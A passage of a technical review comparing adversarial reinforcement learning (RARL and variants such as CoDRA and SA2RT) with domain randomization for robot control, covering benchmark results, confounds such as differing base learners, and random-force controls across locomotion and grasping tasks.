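| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 |

Being robust to altered commands therefore did little to protect against altered physics, at least this far from the defaults. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues, whose action adversary made PPO perform worse on three of four tasks when body masses changed.

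RRLS also repeats five of the 19 tasks on which Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with randomization. The worst-case difference has the same direction in both studies on all five tasks, and so does the difference in means, except on HumanoidStandup, where the two methods have nearly the same mean. Agreement between separate research groups makes the pattern more credible than either set of runs alone. But in RRLS, only Ant shows a worst-case difference clearly outside the noise, so the repetition supports the modest claim that a good parameter adversary can raise the worst score on some tasks while lowering the mean.

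### Robust-Gymnasium has no randomized policy to compare

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, from walking robots to robot hands, and lets researchers add random or adversarial disturbances to the sensor readings, rewards, commands or physics. Researchers could use it to compare the two methods, but the published experiments include neither RARL nor domain randomization as a training method, so they don't show how the two compare.

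Two of the experiments come close to a direct comparison of the two methods. In one, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the states or commands of PPO policies on HalfCheetah. Scores fell faster for policies that had trained without the noise, so training with it helped, but the experiment didn't include an adversary for comparison.

In the other experiment, a large language model chose noise between 0.2 and 0.8 for Ant's sensor readings. This lowered PPO's score more than uniform random noise from the same range. Part of the difference may come from the size of the noise alone, since uniform noise averages 0.5 and the language model could stay near 0.8. The experiment also compares the two methods only as attacks on a policy, so it doesn't show which would be better to train against.

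Schott and colleagues describe the RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium libraries as new and not widely used, which helps explain why so few later papers report results on either.

### RobustRLlib: more methods, less evenly matched

The broadest test is RobustRLlib, which ran 20 algorithms under 220 changed conditions. Twelve of the algorithms learn from fixed datasets. The other eight learn by acting in the simulator, including domain randomization on SAC (DR-SAC) and RARL on both PPO and TRPO. Chen and colleagues tested these eight under 110 of the conditions. They trained five policies per method and task, froze them, and ran each for 20 episodes in every condition.

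The 110 conditions cover Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, a reaching task for a robot arm, a ball in a maze and a car-racing game. Each condition changes one property of the nominal environment. For the three walking and running robots, that property is gravity, morphology (the robot's build) or actuator gear (which sets how much torque a command produces), and it rises or falls by 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent.

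Chen and colleagues rescale every score so that tasks with different rewards can share an average:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean return over the test episodes, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are fixed for each task. On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy, so one point of the score is worth about 33 points of return. The overall scores are averages over conditions, types of change and tasks, so they don't measure worst-case performance.

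A second, more varied set of tests used 22 disturbances, all on Hopper. DR-SAC scored best when commands took effect late and when the physics changed, where it beat both versions of RARL. ATLA-SA-PPO scored best when the tests disturbed the sensor readings or the commands, and Chen and colleagues call it their strongest online method. It trains against a learned adversary, but one that falsifies sensor readings.

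Individual scores appear only in graphs, so the size of DR-SAC's lead over RARL is hard to state. The cause of the lead is even harder to identify because the methods differ in several ways.

| | DR-SAC | RARL-PPO | RARL-TRPO | ATLA-SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base learner | SAC | PPO | TRPO | PPO with a memory of 100 steps |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million | About 5 million |
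| Disturbance on the three walking and running robots | Gravity, morphology and actuator gear, each from 0.9 to 1.1 times the default | Forces of up to 5 N on the feet, and on the torso for HalfCheetah | The same forces | False sensor readings |
| Plain base learner in the same tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, without memory and with 2 million steps |

ATLA-SA-PPO also penalizes the policy for reacting very differently to similar readings. Its success could come from the adversary, that penalty, the memory or the longer training, so it is only weak evidence that the adversary itself helps.

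### Tests that follow the randomized parameters

On the three walking and running robots, the main grid varies the same three quantities that DR-SAC randomized in training. Of the 72 conditions for these robots, 18 are at the edge of the training range, at 0.9 or 1.1 times the default. The other 54 are outside it, with changes of up to 40 per cent, so they are larger versions of the changes DR-SAC was trained on.

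RARL did not train on these changes. Its adversary could imitate them only by applying up to 5 N to the foot or torso, which is small compared with some of them. At the default mass in RRLS, Hopper's torso weighs about 35 N, so a 40 per cent rise in gravity adds 14 N to the torso alone. That is nearly three times the force the adversary could apply, and Hopper's adversary pushed on the foot, not the torso.

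The reaching task has a similar overlap. DR-SAC trained on changes in the arm's morphology and actuator gear, and the tests change the same two quantities by larger amounts. RARL's adversary in this task adds up to 0.1 to the arm's movement command, which this report calls an action adversary, although it has the same label as the force adversary used on Hopper. In the maze, DR-SAC trained with 0 to 7.5 N of dry friction, and the tests apply 10 to 40 N. The maze tests also include commands turned against the policy, which neither the randomized friction nor the randomized gear represents directly.

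The separate Hopper tests are somewhat more balanced. Three of the five changes to the physics alter actuator gear, either by a fixed amount or gradually within the episode. Another adds random noise to the robot's state. The last pushes the torso sideways with 60 N for about a tenth of a second every two seconds. This push resembles RARL's training more than DR-SAC's, but it is twelve times as strong as the adversary's limit and acts on a different part of the body. DR-SAC's lead on these tests could still come mostly from its training with varied gear.

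The method that leads under delay on Hopper trained there without any delay, so training with delay can't explain its lead. Training across several values of gravity and gear may produce a more cautious gait that also tolerates late commands. Alternatively, SAC may handle delay better than PPO.

### Separating the method from its base learner

The way to tell these explanations apart is to compare each robust method with its own base learner under the same tests. If $G$ is a method's gain over that base learner, the difference between DR-SAC and RARL-PPO has two parts:

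$$S_{\text{DR-SAC}}-S_{\text{RARL-PPO}}=\left(S_{\text{SAC}}-S_{\text{PPO}}\right)+\left(G_{\text{DR}}-G_{\text{RARL}}\right)$$

The first part exists even if neither method does anything useful. In the invented example below, it is large enough to reverse the ranking.

| | Plain base learner | With the robust method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization on SAC | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| RARL on PPO | 48 | 58 | 10 |

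The randomized policy scores 8 points higher than RARL, but its base learner, SAC, scores 12 points higher than RARL's base learner. RARL therefore improves on its base learner by 4 points more than randomization does.

The choice of base learner seems to have mattered in RobustRLlib. Chen and colleagues found that methods that reuse old experience, such as those built on SAC, generally scored higher on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while PPO and related methods did better in the maze and the racing game. A raw comparison of DR-SAC with RARL-PPO would therefore tend to favor randomization on the first three tasks and RARL on the other two, regardless of what the disturbances contributed. However, the averages behind these findings include the robust methods, so they aren't a clean measure of the base learners.

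Chen and colleagues calculate gains over the base learner only for groups of methods. The group that changes the simulated environment during training consists of DR-SAC and the two versions of RARL. Its average gain is 6.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 to 9.6. They report that this average covers two methods, apparently DR-SAC and RARL-PPO, since they never ran TRPO, the base learner for the other version of RARL, on its own. Each method could have gained about 7 points, or one could have gained 13 and the other nothing. The average therefore shows that changing the environment helped, but not which way of changing it helped more.

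A second figure for the same group, 9.6 points, compares it with the average of six standard algorithms. Four of those six learn from recorded data and were run on partly different tasks. The extra 3 points over the first figure therefore come from the choice of base learners and reference algorithms, and from including RARL-TRPO, not from robustness training. The group that trains against false readings or rewrites past experience gained 5.5 points over the base learner, with an interval that overlaps the first group's almost entirely.

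Even separate gains for DR-SAC and RARL-PPO wouldn't show which method is better, because the same method can add different amounts to different base learners. A weak policy has more room to improve, and an adversary that SAC can withstand may be too strong for PPO. The cleanest design would run randomization and RARL on the same base learner, with the same number of simulated steps, and then repeat both on a second base learner. RobustRLlib contains a PPO version of domain randomization that would have allowed part of this comparison, but the main grid leaves it out and so doesn't compare randomization with RARL on PPO.

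Matching the training steps would also take care, because Chen and colleagues don't specify whether RARL's two million steps include the episodes that train only the adversary. If they do, and the two networks shared the steps equally, the policy learned from about one million steps, half as many as plain PPO.

RRLS uses TD3 as the base learner for every method, and randomization still had a higher mean than RARL on all five tasks. But its randomized policies trained on the whole test range, so each benchmark controls for only one of randomization's advantages.

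### A humanoid and a drawer

Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller study in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel. In one task a Unitree G1 humanoid walks, and in the other a Franka arm opens a drawer. All five methods use PPO here, which removes the difference in base learners, but RARL isn't among the five. The study used three training seeds per method and 128 test episodes per condition. The learned adversary, ATLA-PPO, shifts the policy's sensor readings by up to 0.05 and applies no forces.

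ATLA-PPO also trains on randomized physics. If its randomization were identical to DR-PPO's, the comparison would show what an observation adversary adds to randomization. The randomization may be identical on the drawer task, but this is less certain on the humanoid task because the benchmark's general training settings include stronger and more frequent pushes than the settings listed for DR-PPO.

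The two methods also differ in how much of their simulation trains the policy. On the humanoid, each method used about 147 million steps. DR-PPO used all of them to train the policy. ATLA-PPO divided them into 750 rounds of two equal phases, apparently one to train the policy and one to train the adversary, so its policy would have learned from half as many steps.

The drawer tests measure success under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a cabinet 40 per cent heavier than normal or commands delayed by 67 milliseconds. An episode succeeds if the robot opens the drawer by more than 0.30 metres. A second measure counts the episodes in which the total penalty for straining the arm against its joint limits is no more than 20.

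| Method | Episodes that opened the drawer | Episodes within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| DR-PPO | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR-PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

The policy trained with domain randomization opened the drawer almost every time, but it always exceeded the joint budget. On a real arm, it could wear out or damage the joints and still score almost perfectly.

DR-PPO's failure on the joint test is more likely due to its training objective, which had no joint constraint, than to the randomization. SPiDR-PPO also trains on randomized physics, but with the budget as a constraint, and it mostly passed the test. It runs the same action under several versions of the physics and raises the estimated cost where the predicted outcomes differ, which keeps the policy away from movements with uncertain results. An adversary trained only to lower the task reward would not directly train the policy to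 protect its joints either.

Two measures conflicted in a similar way on the walking task. Performance was the humanoid's return under five conditions beyond the training ranges, including a very slippery floor and links 50 per cent heavier than normal. Safety was the share of episodes in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds while its commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest performance stayed up in only about a quarter of those episodes. Under delay, SPiDR-PPO had both the best return and the best survival rate.

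## Must the disturbance be learned, or do random forces work as well?

RARL disturbs the robot with forces that a trained network chooses, while domain randomization draws physical parameters at random. If one method beats the other, the reason could be either the kind of disturbance or the use of a network to choose it.

| | Random draws | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parameters | Domain randomization | Parameter adversary, such as M2TD3 |
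| External forces | Random-force control | Force adversary, such as RARL |

The M2TD3 experiments compare the two methods in the top row, where both vary masses and friction, so they test what learning adds in that case. Testing what learning adds for forces requires a control policy trained with random forces of similar size on the same part of the body. If this policy does as well as RARL's, the robot only needed practice against forces, and the second network added nothing. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with a policy trained without disturbances, so random forces might have produced the same gain.

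### What a fair control has to match

Random forces that change at every step mostly cancel out, so matching their size to the adversary's isn't enough for a fair comparison. Over $n$ steps, independent zero-mean draws with standard deviation $\sigma$ add up to a total push of typical size $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while a steady push of size $\sigma$ adds up to $\sigma n$. With $\sigma = 3$ and 25 steps, the totals are 15 and 75. A learned adversary can keep pushing in one direction, so a control that redraws its force at every step removes both the learning and the steady push.

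The designer could make random forces steadier by holding each one for a second or a whole episode, or by generating them with a network that has random, untrained weights, as researchers have done in hand manipulation. The network's output depends on the robot's state but isn't aimed at the policy's weaknesses. The cleanest control would replay the adversary's forces from other episodes, which would keep their size and pattern over time and remove only their connection to what the robot is doing.

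### A control on two pendulums

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, included a random-force control in a comparison of seven methods, one of them their own adversarial method, CoDRA. The tasks are the single and double pendulum, both balanced on a moving cart. The policy pays a cost at each step, so lower scores are better. For the single pendulum the cost is

$$c=\theta^2+0.1\,x^2+0.001\,a^2$$

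where θ is the pole's angle from vertical, $x$ is the cart's distance from the center and $a$ is the motor command. Episodes last 100 steps, even if the pole falls. The double pendulum adds the square of the second pole's angle, and an episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip drops too low.

All seven methods used DDPG with the same network sizes and learning rates, 100,000 training steps and 20 random seeds:

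- Plain DDPG trained without disturbances.
- Domain randomization rescaled the masses once per episode, with log-uniform draws. On the single pendulum, the factors ranged from 0.25 to 8 for the pole and from 0.5 to 2 for the cart. On the double pendulum, they ranged from 0.5 to 2 for each pole.
- RARL trained a force adversary to push the pole sideways with a force of up to 2.5 on the single pendulum, or the upper pole with up to 5 on the double pendulum.
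- CoDRA pushed in the same places with the same limits.
- Two action adversaries interfered with the motor commands. PR-DDPG's adversary replaced the command with a probability of 0.1, and NR-DDPG's contributed a tenth of every command.
- The random-force control pushed the same pole as the force adversaries, with a new force at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

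One set of tests applied a constant sideways force between 0 and 6. The other changed the masses and applied no force. Mass randomization had an advantage in the mass tests because its training ranges covered the tested masses. No method trained on the constant force, although an adversary that can push steadily comes closer to it than random forces that change at every step do.

### How CoDRA limits its adversary

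A RARL adversary gains from any increase in cost, however much force it takes. CoDRA makes the adversary maximize cost relative to force, using the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k\|w_k\|^2\right]}$$

where $w_k$ is the force at step $k$. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it only helps the adversary if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose a unit force produces a cost of 2. If doubling the force raises the cost to 6, the RARL adversary prefers the larger force, but CoDRA's ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If the larger force topples the pole and raises the cost to 12, the ratio rises to 3 and CoDRA's adversary prefers it too.

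To train the networks, Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into a difference between two terms. They ignore the control policy's small influence on the force term, so the policy's update points in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training. The ratio therefore affects the policy only by changing the forces the policy trains against.

The ratio has a problem when forces are very small. A pendulum that starts slightly off vertical has some cost even if nothing pushes it, so the ratio grows without limit as the force approaches zero, and the adversary could win by barely pushing. In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to the denominators that scale the two updates. When both value estimates are positive, this amounts to using

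$$\frac{\text{cost}+1}{\text{squared force}+1}$$

This version stays finite at zero force. Lee and Lee say that CoDRA needs no trade-off parameter, but the added 1 has a similar effect. Replacing the 1 with another number, or measuring the same cost in different units, would change how much force benefits the adversary.

The ratio draws on H-infinity control, but it covers only the adversary CoDRA has trained, not every disturbance. Lee and Lee state that the ratio gives no formal guarantee.

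### The single pendulum

The table gives each method's average cost over 20 seeds. "Worst masses" is the highest of these averages across 15 combinations of pole and cart mass.

| Method | Largest force | Worst masses | Default pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 28.76 | 19.40 | 0.61 |
| Random forces | 41.01 | 39.23 | 1.45 |
| Mass randomization | 53.59 | 11.78 | 0.78 |
| CoDRA | 34.14 | 16.67 | 1.91 |
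| RARL | 28.48 | 21.85 | 0.59 |
| NR-DDPG | 34.66 | 28.73 | 8.17 |
| PR-DDPG | 43.33 | 20.28 | 4.24 |

Under the largest force, RARL's cost was little more than half that of mass randomization, but only 1 per cent lower than that of plain DDPG. At the worst masses, RARL's cost was 13 per cent higher than plain DDPG's. The adversary therefore did little to improve the policy under force, and RARL beat randomization there because randomization made the policy worse.

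Randomizing the mass during training led to a 39 per cent lower cost than plain DDPG at the worst masses. But it also led to by far the highest cost under a steady push, so training with different masses did not carry over to forces. Training with forces did not help with masses here either, even though a force can imitate a wrong mass. At the worst masses, RARL and random forces both had higher costs than plain DDPG, and random forces had the highest cost of any method.

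Results varied widely between seeds. Under the largest force, RARL's cost had a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 19. CoDRA had the second-lowest cost of the seven methods at the worst masses, but it did not beat all the others in any test. The experiment gives no reason to prefer a learned force on this task.

### The double pendulum

CoDRA did much better on the double pendulum. For each test, the table compares it with the other method that had the lowest average cost. The $t$ value is the difference in their average costs divided by the standard error of that difference. Negative values favor CoDRA, and values above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the methods were equally good.

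| Test | CoDRA | Best other method | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | Random forces, 0.91 | −4.1 |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | Random forces, 2.54 | −5.9 |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | RARL, 5.13 | −6.8 |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | RARL, 8.01 | −2.1 |
| Average over nine mass combinations | 0.89 | Random forces, 1.28 | −1.3 |
| Light lower pole, heavy upper pole | 6.17 | PR-DDPG, 1.65 | +4.6 |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's policies fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while policies trained with plain DDPG, mass randomization, RARL or either of the two action adversaries fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At a force of 6, which is beyond the adversary's training limit, CoDRA's policies fell in 78 per cent and did only marginally better than the others.

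Training with random forces also worked well. Among the six methods other than CoDRA, it had the lowest cost for forces of up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. In those eight, it even beat mass randomization, which was trained on the whole range of tested masses. It did worse than RARL only under the two strongest forces. On this task, most of the benefit of training with forces didn't require learned forces.

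CoDRA had a lower cost than random forces in the same eight mass combinations, but the difference between their averages could be due to chance. One combination, a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, raised CoDRA's average. Its cost there was 6.17, which means its average over the other eight was only about 0.23.

Lee and Lee conclude that the adversary helps most when an unregulated one would do the most damage to training. Another possibility is that some of the other policies hadn't finished learning the task. Every episode starts with the poles almost upright, yet plain DDPG's cost without any force was about 30 times CoDRA's, so its policies must have let the cart drift or dropped the poles in some episodes. Pushes give a policy more practice at recovering, so they may have sped up learning in general. A longer run might have reduced the gap.

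RARL's policy also trained less. RARL updated the policy and the adversary in alternating blocks of ten episodes, so the policy trained in only about half of the episodes, while CoDRA updated both networks at every step. The gap between CoDRA and RARL could therefore come partly from the training schedule, not only from the ratio.

### Were the random forces a fair match?

The random force was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 on both tasks, so it had no upper limit. The adversary's force was limited to 2.5 on one task and 5 on the other.

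| | Single pendulum | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the learned force | 2.5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the random force | 3 | 3 |
| Random draws beyond the learned limit | About 40% | About 10% |

The random forces averaged about 2.4 in size. On the single pendulum, that was almost as large as the adversary's maximum force, which may explain why random forces did so badly there. On the double pendulum, it was only about half the adversary's maximum. But CoDRA discourages its adversary from using large forces, so these maximums don't show which policy trained under stronger forces.

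The random forces were also far less steady than the test forces, which pushed in one direction for the whole episode. A learned adversary could push that way in training, but the random force almost never did. RARL's advantage over random forces at 4 and 6 may have come from practice with steady pushes, whether or not those pushes targeted weaknesses. Training with a random force held constant through each episode, within the adversary's limits, would test this.

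Lee and Lee show that this random force does not reproduce CoDRA's results on the double pendulum, but they don't rule out that another random one would.

### An early comparison of random and adversarial noise

*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* compared random with adversarial disturbances in 2017, the same year that RARL appeared. In it, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues presented a training method called ARPL and tested it in four MuJoCo environments with three types of noise. Dynamics noise changed parameters such as mass or friction, process noise changed the robot's state directly, and observation noise changed what the policy observed.

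Mandlekar and colleagues generated each type of disturbance both randomly and adversarially, in training and in testing, and varied how often it occurred. This changes how the disturbance is chosen while keeping its type the same, as a random-force control is meant to do.

*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning through Active Construction of Physically-Plausible Perturbations* (ARPL) computes disturbances from a gradient instead of training a second network to produce them. The gradient of the policy's loss with respect to the observed state gives the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most, and ARPL scales this gradient to produce the disturbance. This takes little computation, but it considers only the immediate effect of a change. A learned adversary can set up a fall over many steps, for example by pushing a robot one way and then reversing as it corrects itself. The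 paper reports superior resilience for ARPL, but gradient-based noise is different enough from a learned force that the result is weak evidence about RARL.

### Random pushes on legged robots

Domain randomization for legged robots normally includes random pushes, so a learned force adversary has to improve on a policy already trained with them.

Recent work often makes the pushes stronger as training progresses. *SAC-Loco* (2025) trains a quadruped controller with forces that start at four random moments in each episode and last for random durations. The forces and the commanded speeds both increase during training, and the simulator also randomizes the physics. *ADAPT* (2026) applies forces to selected parts of a humanoid's body on a similar schedule. It also gives the policy an estimate of the current disturbance, calculated from the robot's dynamics, so the policy doesn't have to infer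 the push from the robot's movements.

Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, used scheduled disturbances in six directions to train a policy that adjusts the gait and foot placement of a quadruped's conventional controller. With the policy, the robot survived 77 per cent of simulated tests on average, against 50 per cent with the conventional controller alone. Scheduled disturbances can therefore be part of a successful system, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect or include a learned adversary.

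A policy may also resist pushes without any practice against them. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Laikago, a quadruped robot, without pushes or randomized physics. In simulation, the trotting policies could recover from a sideways force of about 50 N that lasted five seconds, and the pacing policies from about 43 N. If this robot had been trained with random or learned forces, surviving a push of that size would not show that those forces had helped. Ordinary reinforcement learning already gives a policy some practice at recovering from unexpected states, because it adds random variation to the policy's commands so that it can explore.

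### Replacing random pushes with learned ones

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, replaced the random pushes on a quadruped with a learned force adversary. They kept the rest of the domain randomization, including friction, motor strength and delay, so their experiment comes much closer to a random-force control than most comparisons of RARL with randomization do.

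Their adversary receives a reward for increasing the robot's cost $C$, which measures errors in speed, orientation and body height. It also pays for the force $d$ it uses:

$$C-\eta\,\|d\|$$

The designer sets η, the penalty per newton of force. A matching constraint trains the policy to keep its cost below η times the force, though the cost may go somewhat higher when the robot moves to a better state. This constraint resembles the one Zhai and colleagues added to RARL. CoDRA has no fixed penalty per newton because it compares the proportional increase in cost with the proportional increase in squared force.

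Long and colleagues trained policies with random or learned forces of up to 100 N, each with and without the constraint. They adjusted the random baseline to suit the task by raising the maximum force steadily from zero during training, because training collapsed when random forces could reach 100 N from the start.

The first test applied continuous random forces of up to 100 N, the kind that the baseline policy, trained with random forces, had faced late in training. The policy trained with learned forces but no constraint failed immediately on stairs, slopes and uneven ground. The policy trained with learned forces and the constraint kept to its commanded speed as well as the baseline on slopes, and better than the baseline on stairs and uneven ground.

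The policy trained with both the learned forces and the constraint also did better in the second test, where a stronger force of 150 N pushed the robot's trunk for half a second every four seconds. It followed its commands more accurately and recovered better, especially on stairs and uneven ground.

In a third test, Long and colleagues froze all four policies and trained a new adversary against each. The other three policies failed at the first attack, while the full method withstood many. One of those three combined random forces with the constraint, so the constraint alone didn't provide this protection. But the new adversaries were trained by the same process as the adversary in the full method, which gave that method an advantage.

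The learned forces may also have been stronger. If the random forces were uniform between zero and a limit that rose from 0 to 100 N, they averaged about 25 N over training. The learned adversary could use 100 N at any time, though it was penalized for using force. Long and colleagues argue that random pushes are too easy late in training in both size and direction, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A test that applied the adversary's own force sizes in random directions would separate them.

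Long and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which a smaller quadruped walked on its hind legs. Both the random and the learned forces could reach 50 N in training, and the tests used brief pushes of 100 to 150 N. The policy trained with learned forces fell much less often. Each method had 32 test runs but apparently only one trained policy, so luck in training could explain some of the difference. On real robots, the policies trained with the learned adversary withstood kicks, pulls and collisions, but they do not report testing a policy trained with random forces in the same trials.

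### Equal limits on a humanoid

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared random and learned disturbances with the same targets and limits on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The disturbances altered sensor readings and motor commands, so the comparison doesn't test random pushes, but it does address whether learning helps when the size and type of disturbance stay the same.

The SA2RT method uses an adversary that decides at each step whether to interfere and receives a penalty λ each time it does. In one example, it mostly left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb stairs. This learned disturbance replaced the random one in training. The table gives the share of simulated trials in which the robot completed its task.

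| Test disturbance | No disturbance in training | Random disturbance in training | Learned disturbance in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Training with random forces was enough for tests with random forces. Training against a learned adversary did better on those tests by only 3 points, less than the variation in the results. Random training gave no protection against learned attacks, but that test favors the policy that had trained against such attacks, so it shows more about deliberate attacks than about ordinary disturbances.

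Training against the learned adversary also improved performance when there was no disturbance. On the locomotion task, the error in the robot's speed was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25 after training with random forces. This is better evidence of a general benefit, because neither method had trained specifically for the undisturbed test. But the adversarial training started from an already trained policy. If the randomly trained policy received less training in total, that difference could explain part of the gain.

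As attacks grew stronger, the policy trained against an adversary that attacked at every step lost performance in the undisturbed simulator faster than the randomly trained policy did. Letting the adversary choose when to attack reduced this loss. Performance improved as λ increased from 0.001 to 0.1, then worsened as λ increased to 10 because the adversary hardly attacked. A learned adversary could therefore be better or worse than random noise of the same maximum size, depending on how often it attacked.

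On the real robot, the average success rate over five types of terrain was 65 per cent with random training and 90 per cent with SA2RT.

### Adding an adversary to randomization

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* first compared random pushes with a learned adversary as ways of finding failures in quadruped controllers. The researchers took a simple walking policy for ANYmal, a 50-kilogram quadruped, and applied four kinds of random push to its body, with forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas a learned adversary with the same limits made the robot fall every time.

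Zero falls in 1,000 trials suggests that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Random pushes would give the policy very little practice at those falls, even if it trained on many ordinary pushes. People also found these falls hard to cause. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the robot with a joystick, only three succeeded, even though they could also change its commanded direction.

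An adversary that finds more falls doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, because it may train the policy against only one kind of fall. The researchers trained an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction, then fine-tuned the policy against it. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction the fine-tuning had left out. Random pushes would have covered both directions, though less effectively.

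The main comparison was between a policy trained without random pushes, a second trained with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and a third that started as the second and was then fine-tuned against a learned adversary. The researchers trained a new adversary against each policy and measured the smallest force limit at which the adversary could still topple the robot. This limit was higher for the fine-tuned policy than for the one trained with random pushes alone.

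This shows that training against an adversary can improve a policy already trained with random pushes, at least against other adversaries. It doesn't show how much of the improvement required an adversary, because the comparison doesn't include a policy given the same amount of extra training with random pushes. It also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned policy handled random pushes any better.

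RARL's usual objective, which rewards the adversary for lowering the walking policy's return, was bad at finding falls. The adversary made the robot follow its commanded speed poorly and strain its motors, but didn't make it fall. The successful adversary was rewarded for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the joints, and penalized for every step the robot stayed up. Walking rewards combine many goals, so the easiest way to lower the return may not cause the failure the designer cares about.

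The researchers then fine-tuned a stronger controller that had already walked through caves and snow. The learned adversary replaced the random disturbances with a probability of 5 per cent, because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious. The adversary could combine false orientation readings, altered speed commands and forces of up to 15 N on the feet. Within these limits, no single type of attack could topple the original controller, but any two together could. Even random disturbances of all three types would rarely combine in the right way, at the right moment, to topple it.

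After fine-tuning, a new adversary failed to topple the simulated robot, and the real robot also withstood new attacks on its readings and commands. Fine-tuning had little effect on ordinary walking. Across four simulated terrains, the average error in following commands changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second.

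## What does the evidence on manipulation show?

Few studies directly compare the two methods on manipulation, which means moving objects with a robot arm or hand. The closest is OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which tried learned adversaries alongside randomized physics but described the outcome in a few sentences, without scores. Other experiments cover part of the question. The active domain randomization study compared a learned sampler with uniform sampling on arm tasks, but the sampler was trained to find changed behaviour instead of low returns. In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran both methods on a reaching task, but with a different base learner for each, and the adversary in their drawer task only falsified sensor readings.

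Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies that compare either adversaries or randomization with no robustness training. Each method helped in the studies that tested it, but this is too little evidence to say which works better for manipulation.

### Grasping against a shake or a snatch

A year before RARL, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained a real two-armed Baxter robot to pick up objects from a table. The grasping network takes a patch of a camera image and estimates the chance of success for each of 18 gripper angles. If a grasp succeeds, a second network, the adversary, gets one attempt to dislodge the object. One adversary chooses among 15 ways to shake the gripper. Another chooses among 36 ways to grab the object with the robot's free arm and pull.

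The adversary changes what the robot learns from each grasp. Without it, a grasp counts as a full success if the gripper's force sensor detects an object, however loosely the fingers hold it. With it, the training target for a successful grasp is

$$1-w\,p$$

where $p$ is the adversary network's estimate of its best chance of dislodging the object and $w$ is a weight that the designer sets. If $w$ is 1, a loose grasp with $p=0.8$ counts for 0.2 and a firm one with $p=0.1$ counts for 0.9. A failed grasp counts for zero.

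The table gives the share of successful grasps in 100 attempts, ten on each of ten unfamiliar objects. These tests had no adversary, and the robot only had to lift the object 30 centimetres.

| Training | Weak grip | Full grip |
|---|---|---|
| Extra grasping data, no adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking adversary | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking adversary, then snatching adversary | 65% | 82% |

The baseline learned from 56,000 grasps and the adversarial policies from about 50,000, so the gain didn't come from training on more grasps. If the attempts were independent, the final gains of 18 and 14 points are both more than twice their standard error. The two-point difference between the adversaries at full grip could easily be due to chance. Success also fell on some objects. With a hand tool at full grip, it fell from ten attempts in ten to six.

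The baselines did not include domain randomization, and since the robot learned without a simulator, there were no simulated masses or frictions to randomize. Pinto and colleagues used random shakes to start the adversary's training, but they didn't train a comparison policy on random shakes throughout, which would have been the natural control. Random shakes might have been enough to separate many of the loose grasps from the firm ones, in which case the adversary added less than a reader would conclude from the table.

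*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) replaced the adversary network with a person who tried to disturb the robot's grasps. In a user study, this led to significantly more robust grasps than letting the robot learn alone. The result supports testing each grasp with a disturbance during training, but it doesn't show that a network has to choose the disturbance.

### Disturbed joints and a rival arm

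*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added two kinds of adversary to SAC. The baseline was plain SAC, trained without randomized physics or random disturbances.

In the first task, a robot claw has to turn a three-armed object through 180 degrees within 40 time steps. An action adversary adds a disturbance to the command for each joint. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the disturbance in training could reach 0.6, a value that Jian and colleagues chose after many trials. The policy and the adversary trained in turns, for 20,000 episodes each. The plain SAC policy also trained for 20,000 episodes, so adversarial training used twice as much simulation.

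In simulation, the plain policy began to fail once the learned disturbance exceeded about 0.2. The adversarially trained policy kept working up to about 0.6, the strength it had trained against. Jian and colleagues then moved the policies to a real claw without further training and measured success rates over 50 runs.

| Test disturbance | Training | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
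| Random | Plain SAC | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Random | With adversary | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Learned | Plain SAC | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned | With adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |

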